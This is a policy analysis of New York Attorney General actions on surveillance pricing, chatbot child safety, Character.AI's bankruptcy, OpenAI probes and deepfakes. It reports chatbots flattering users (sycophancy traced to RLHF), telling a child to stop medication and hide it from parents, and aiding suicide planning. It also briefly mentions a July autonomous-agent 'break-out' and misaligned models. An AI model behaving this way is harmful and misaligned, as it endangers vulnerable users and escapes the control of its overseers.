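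Other states were taking similar steps. Regulatory Oversight's *Algorithmic and Surveillance-Based Pricing in State AGs' Crosshairs* (2026) notes that New Jersey's governor had backed a ban and California's attorney general had begun investigating businesses that individualize prices.

The second bill in the package would have banned electronic shelf labels in large food and drug stores. These small screens let a store change its prices remotely. A store can't easily use them to charge two people different prices while both are looking at the same shelf, so the link to personal data is weaker than it is online. There was also a labour argument for the bill. Its findings, published by the New York State Legislature, predicted that personalized pricing would eliminate many jobs, and two unions representing retail and food workers joined James at her rally, according to a press release reposted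 by 100 Percent Bronx (2026).

The first bill, the One Fair Price Act, would rewrite section 349-a. The amended State Senate text would ban using personal data to offer customers different prices for the same thing, except for permitted discounts. It would also ban collecting or selling data for that purpose. Its definition of an algorithm expressly includes computer-generated rules, which would make it harder for a company to argue that a machine-learning model isn't an algorithm.

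The bill would give James much more power. She could go to court after giving five days' notice and would no longer have to send a cease-and-desist letter first. She could also seek restitution for customers and write regulations. Penalties would rise to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one. If the grocery app in the earlier example broke the ban and the court counted each customer as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would rise from $10 million to almost $200 million. The money would go to the attorney general's consumer-protection work, so the office would have a financial interest in large penalties.

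In March, Regulatory Oversight described the package as also giving individuals a right to sue. The amended pricing bill does not expressly include that right.

### Would the ban end discounts?

The Business Council of New York State, which represents employers, says the bill would stop shops from offering deals that customers like. In a flyer, the council (2026) describes a shopper who looks at a winter coat, leaves without buying it and later receives an offer of 10% off. The council argues that the bill would ban this offer because the shop used browsing data to give one person a lower price.

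The council quoted an earlier version of the bill, but it still seems to be right about the coat. The amended version lets a shop advertise a sale to win a customer back only if the sale is generally available without the use of personal data. Custom discounts can depend on purchase history, loyalty program membership or a group the customer claims to belong to, such as veterans or teachers, but the bill does not list browsing history.

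The Business Council of New York State goes too far in its memo *S.8623 May / A.9349 Torres* when it extends this to loyalty rewards and coupons in general. The amended bill allows loyalty programs, including better rewards for frequent buyers, if the shop discloses the terms and offers the same deal to everyone who qualifies. The coat shop could give 10% off to everyone who joins its mailing list.

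A ban on individual pricing would protect some shoppers at the expense of others. Suppose three people would pay at most $30, $70 and $100 for the same jacket. Ignoring costs, a shop with a single price does best at $70, where it sells two jackets and takes in $140. With individual prices, it could sell three and take in $200. The first shopper would get a jacket they wouldn't buy at $70, while the third would pay $30 more.

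The bill can't allow all discounts, however, because a shop can disguise a surcharge as a discount. It could raise the jacket's list price from $70 to $100 and send a $30 coupon to everyone except the shopper who would pay the full amount. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring that the shop has genuinely offered the list price to the public for a reasonable time. That rule would be hard to enforce without internal pricing records like those James requested from Instacart.

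### The governor's decision

Both chambers had passed the pricing ban by early June 2026, but not the shelf-label ban (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive*). Later that month, *Talks underway about possible changes to surveillance pricing bill* (Bullard, 2026) reported negotiations over the version that had passed.

In November the Business Council launched a six-figure campaign against the bill. James's office, which had helped write it, disputed the council's claims about discounts and said that voters had just delivered "a mandate for affordability", according to *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing* (Clark, 2026). The election is weak evidence of support for this bill, since a voter can want lower prices and still like personal coupons. The council was still urging a veto on 1 December, according to *NYS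 Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto* (Bolt, 2026).

New York City may ban surveillance pricing regardless of what Hochul decides. The City Council voted 44–5 on 12 November for a ban with fines of up to $1,000 per violation, according to Smalley (2026) in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. A city agency, rather than James, would enforce it.

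Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the bill, according to Wilson Sonsini. She could sign it on condition that legislators amend it later, as she did with the FAIR Business Practices Act and the RAISE Act. The ban would take effect 180 days after becoming law, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026), so if she signed on the last possible day, it would take effect at the end of June 2027. The ban would also remove the label that the retailers are challenging, which might leave the Second Circuit with little to decide. If Hochul vetoes the bill, James can still enforce the disclosure act as long as it survives the appeal.

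## Chatbots, children and deepfakes

In 2025 James signed two joint letters that told chatbot companies to protect children. Joint letters from attorneys general have no legal force, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* pointed out. But they make it harder for a company to claim later that nobody warned it, which could help an attorney general who sues.

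Forty-four attorneys general signed the first letter on 25 August 2025, after internal Meta documents had shown that the company let its AI assistants flirt with children as young as eight. James signed the letter, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States* (2025), but Illinois, North Carolina, South Carolina and Tennessee led the effort. 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* quoted the letter's main threat: "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it."

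A group of 42 attorneys general (2025) sent the second letter on 9 December to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* names Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts as the leaders and lists New York among the states that joined. James's office announced the letter as coming from James and 41 others, according to MLex's *Major tech companies face push from US states for chatbot safeguards* (2025). That wording can give the impression that she led it.

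### What the December letter demanded

The letter connected chatbots to six deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old, and to domestic violence, poisonings and hospitalizations for psychosis. It also listed conversations that parents had reported, including one in which a chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to hide this from their parents. Much of the evidence came from news reports and lawsuits, which justify asking questions but don't prove that a chatbot caused any particular death.

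The attorneys general blamed "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. A sycophantic model produces whatever will win the user's approval, for example by flattering them or feeding their anger. In their letter, the attorneys general traced this partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers that score well. People often like to hear that they are right, so the model can learn to agree with them when it shouldn't.

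The letter defines a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, including one in which the chatbot poses as a human. This is much broader than the everyday meaning of "delusional". It covers even a wrong train time, so no company could honestly promise to eliminate delusional outputs.

The letter listed 16 safeguards and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. Companies were to:

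- test models for harmful outputs before release, and recall products if they couldn't stop dangerous ones;
- keep a warning permanently visible on the screen where people type;
- let outside auditors examine their models, and let independent researchers publish findings without the company's approval;
- notify users who had seen potentially harmful outputs;
- keep decisions about safety separate from efforts to raise revenue.

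Another safeguard was a published protocol for when a company would report conversations about drugs, violence or self-harm to the police, mental health professionals or parents. Such a report could save a life, but it could also stop a teenager from confiding in the chatbot or get them into trouble at home. The letter left each company to decide when to report.

OpenAI said it was reviewing the letter and shared the attorneys general's concerns, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Perplexity said it led the industry in making AI more accurate, while Microsoft, Google and Meta declined to comment. None of the five companies committed to adopting the safeguards in these first responses.

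The letter warned that the companies might be breaking state laws and cited statutes from Maryland, Vermont and several other states. It cited no New York statute, although one written for this kind of product had taken effect a month earlier.

### The AI companion law

Section 1700 of the General Business Law defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a continuing human relationship with its user by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes customer-service bots. Character.AI's characters seem to fit the definition easily, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT is harder to classify. Its memory and friendly tone suggest that the law covers it, but OpenAI could argue that it designed the product to answer questions and do tasks.

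Since 5 November 2025, the law has required companies to make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including by referring users to a crisis service. Companies must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The notice at the start is required only once a day.

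*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1703* (Public.Law) lets the AG sue a company that breaks either duty or is about to. The section expressly allows injunctions, unlike the RAISE Act's penalty section, and doesn't require a warning letter first. Penalties of up to $15,000 a day go to the state's suicide prevention fund.

A company that left out the reminders for 90 days could owe up to $1.35 million. On the most natural reading, that maximum is the same whether the app has 1,000 users or 10 million. A penalty that size could ruin a start-up but would hardly trouble a big company like OpenAI, which would probably worry more about the injunction.

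The reminder is easy to check, since an investigator can open the app and wait three hours. Compliance with the duty to detect signs of suicidal thinking is much harder to check. If a user writes "I won't be a problem for anyone after Friday" and the chatbot asks about weekend plans, the company could say that its system catches most such messages and that the law requires only reasonable efforts. To answer that, the AG would want to know how often the system fails, which could mean demanding the private conversations of people in distress.

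### Children's features and talking toys

Hochul signed two more laws about children and chatbots in 2026. The first limits which chatbot features companies can offer children (Lewis, 2026, *Here's where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul*). It applies from June 2027 and is on the ASSET Unit's list of laws, so James's office expects to enforce it. Until then, the companion law gives a 13-year-old the same two protections as an adult.

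The second, signed in late November, is a five-year moratorium on selling toys that contain AI chatbots, according to Wilson. A sales ban is simpler to enforce than a rule about conversations, because an investigator only has to buy the toy and check whether it contains a chatbot. But the ban also blocks the sale of harmless toys, such as a bear that helps a child practise Spanish.

James could use section 63(12) against a company that kept selling the toys, and ask for refunds for parents, even if the moratorium assigns enforcement to another official.

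### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people create chatbot characters and talk to those made by other users. Some of these characters have posed as therapists and doctors. Several states began investigating the company after a 2024 lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. Kentucky sued it in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called the suit the first chatbot harm case by a state.

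The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two days later, James and 39 other attorneys general filed a notice with the court. The notice, which was not a lawsuit, set out the protections they wanted in any sale and reserved their right to object.

Penalties are hard to collect from a bankrupt company because the state has to compete with other creditors for whatever money is left. The sale gave the attorneys general another source of leverage, because a judge had to approve it and could attach conditions.

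They were worried mainly about the data. The proposed sale included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The chats covered subjects such as eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and came with IP addresses and risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. The October notice also warned about voice recordings.

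James and the others wanted effective age checks, safeguards against harmful content and a chance for users to see or delete their information before a sale, according to *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026). They also wanted to stop a buyer from training AI on private conversations without valid consent. Character.AI had voluntarily ended open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025, but a new owner could reverse that decision.

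*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reported in early November that the company's draft contract for bidders left out all nine of the states' conditions. The app's first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, then made its offer conditional on a court order transferring users' chats without further consent, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). The states, now 41 and the District of Columbia, objected again on 20 November, arguing that the buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data.

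Smirks and Pangs won the auction. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI valued the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million, mostly for a licence to some of the technology.

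Character.AI denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts and chats, and that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to the buyer.

That last promise addresses much of what the states feared, but a child who signed up with a false birth date may still count as an adult. The promise also doesn't settle what happens to models trained on children's chats. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that deleting a conversation doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. The states asked the judge to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data, citing past cases in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained information.

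Those cases show that the remedy exists, but in them the FTC acted against companies for their own violations. Here a bankruptcy judge would have to remove some of the most valuable assets from a sale while the allegations about training remain unproven. Excluding the data seems much more achievable than excluding the models.

The court had not ruled on the sale by 5 December, with a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December. At the states' urging, it had already ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who reviews how a sale would affect users. Even if the judge adds no conditions, the new owner will have to follow New York's companion law when it serves New Yorkers.

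### New York's subpoena and the eight lawsuits against OpenAI

James has gone beyond writing letters to OpenAI. On 12 June 2026 the company received a subpoena from her on behalf of a coalition of states, according to a source quoted by Méndez and Seetharaman (2026) in *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*. The subpoena asked for documents on advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, health data, minors and older people. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* reported that the coalition included 42 attorneys general and that James led the subpoena.

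Accounts differ on which state led the OpenAI investigation with James. ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* names Colorado, while ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* names California. OpenAI said it would engage constructively. It also pointed to its parental tools, its system for estimating users' ages and its ban on advertising aimed at children, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026).

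Four months later, on 14 October, eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had already sued in June. New York was not among the states that sued. Five of the eight had signed the December warning letter before filing their lawsuits.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states' main claim is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. They say ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and helped people plan suicide or violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents, after the July break-out.

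OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). It said it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident. Its best argument may be timing, because the incidents in the complaints may all predate the teen version of ChatGPT it introduced in August. The states doubt that the current version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found in October that some of the teen version's protections didn't work as intended.

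James could bring a similar deception claim under section 349. It would be strongest if based on specific statements, such as the ages on the app's label. The records that the June subpoena demanded could show what OpenAI knew when it made such statements.

### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person. In early 2026 James and 34 other attorneys general wrote to xAI after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of women and children without consent. They said the company's recent changes didn't protect people adequately, according to *New York AG Letitia James-Led Bipartisan Coalition Presses xAI Over Grok Safeguards*. They asked how xAI would prevent new images, remove existing ones and suspend the users responsible. Morristown Minute's *NJ Joins National Call to Curb Deepfake Pornography and AI Exploitation* reported that 47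 attorneys general separately pressed technology and payment companies to block tools for making such images. It is unclear whether James was among them.

New York law gives the main roles in dealing with intimate deepfakes to district attorneys and victims rather than the attorney general. Section 245.15 of the Penal Law makes it a misdemeanor to share an intimate image of someone without consent and with intent to harm them, and it has covered digitally faked images since 2023. District attorneys usually prosecute that crime. Victims can sue for damages and a court order under section 52-c of the Civil Rights Law, even if the image was labeled as fake. The federal Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC enforces that duty.

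The AG could sue under section 63(12), which would suit a case against a website that regularly publishes fake nudes to humiliate people. A company like xAI would be harder to sue, because the user may intend to harm the woman in the picture while the company intends only to sell a chatbot. The ban on unfair practices is also hard to apply, because it protects consumers and the woman may never have used Grok.

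### Elections and cloned voices

James's office held a symposium on generative AI in April 2024 and published advice on spotting AI-generated election misinformation before that year's presidential election. Also in 2024, the legislature required political communications to carry a label if they contain deceptive fake media. Section 14-106 of the Election Law lets a candidate whose voice or likeness appears in an unlabelled fake ask a judge to stop its distribution, but it does not give the attorney general the same right.

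That leaves a gap when a fake imitates someone other than a candidate. Suppose someone uses a clone of an election official's voice to call voters and tell them that police will check for unpaid fines at the polls. No candidate appears in the recording, so no candidate could sue under that section. James could instead use the civil-rights laws against voter intimidation, as she did over robocalls that two political operatives sent to Black voters in 2020. The operatives agreed in 2024 to pay up to $1.25 million. Their calls didn't use AI, but voter intimidation is illegal whether or not the voice is cloned.

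Existing law also covers voice-cloning scams. A caller who poses as a jailed grandson to get bail money is committing fraud. But the caller is hard to find, and may be abroad and using a false number. The company that sold the cloning tool is easier to find, but James would have to show that the company itself broke the law.
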